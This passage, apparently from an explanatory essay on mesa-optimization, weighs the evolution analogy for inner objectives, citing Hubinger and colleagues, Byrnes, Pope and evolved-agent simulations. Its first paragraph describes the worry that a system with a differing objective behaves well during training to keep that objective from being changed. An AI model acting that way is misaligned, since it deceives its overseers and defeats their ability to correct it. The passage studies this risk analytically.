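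They expect this to be more likely when tasks are varied, because a network can't store a good response to every situation, and a general method of searching for one may be simpler. Training only rewards behaviour, though, so the internal objective could differ from the one the designers intended and still give good results on the training tasks. The difference would show up when the situation changed. Their main example is evolution, which selected humans for leaving offspring, yet humans pursue other goals and sometimes use contraception to do so. They worry most about a system with a different objective that behaves well during training to keep that objective from being changed.

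Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), argues that comparing evolution to AI training matches the wrong levels. Evolution found the brain's learning algorithm, whereas people write the learning algorithms used in AI. Training a network would then correspond to a human lifetime, and the designers' work would correspond to evolution. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), adds that evolution could shape human values only indirectly, through the genes that guide learning, whereas developers adjust the trained network itself. If they are right, the gap between human goals and reproductive success is weak evidence about AI systems.

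Wang and colleagues' recurrent agents are a partial answer to Byrnes, because gradient descent produced a learning method that nobody wrote. In-context learning in language models is another case, and it arose without anyone setting up a series of learning tasks. But a system can learn without optimising in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The evolved bees, for example, adjust a few weights after each meal but never compare possible actions against an objective.

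Ackley and Littman's agents come closer, because they learned to raise the ratings they got from an inherited network, and a high rating did not guarantee offspring. Their inner goal could therefore differ from what selection favoured. But the designers built the separate rating network into every agent, so the simulation can't show whether a search would produce such a structure by itself. The protective motive that worries Hubinger and colleagues would require an agent to plan ahead and to have information about how its makers score it, and none of the small evolved networks can plan or has that information.
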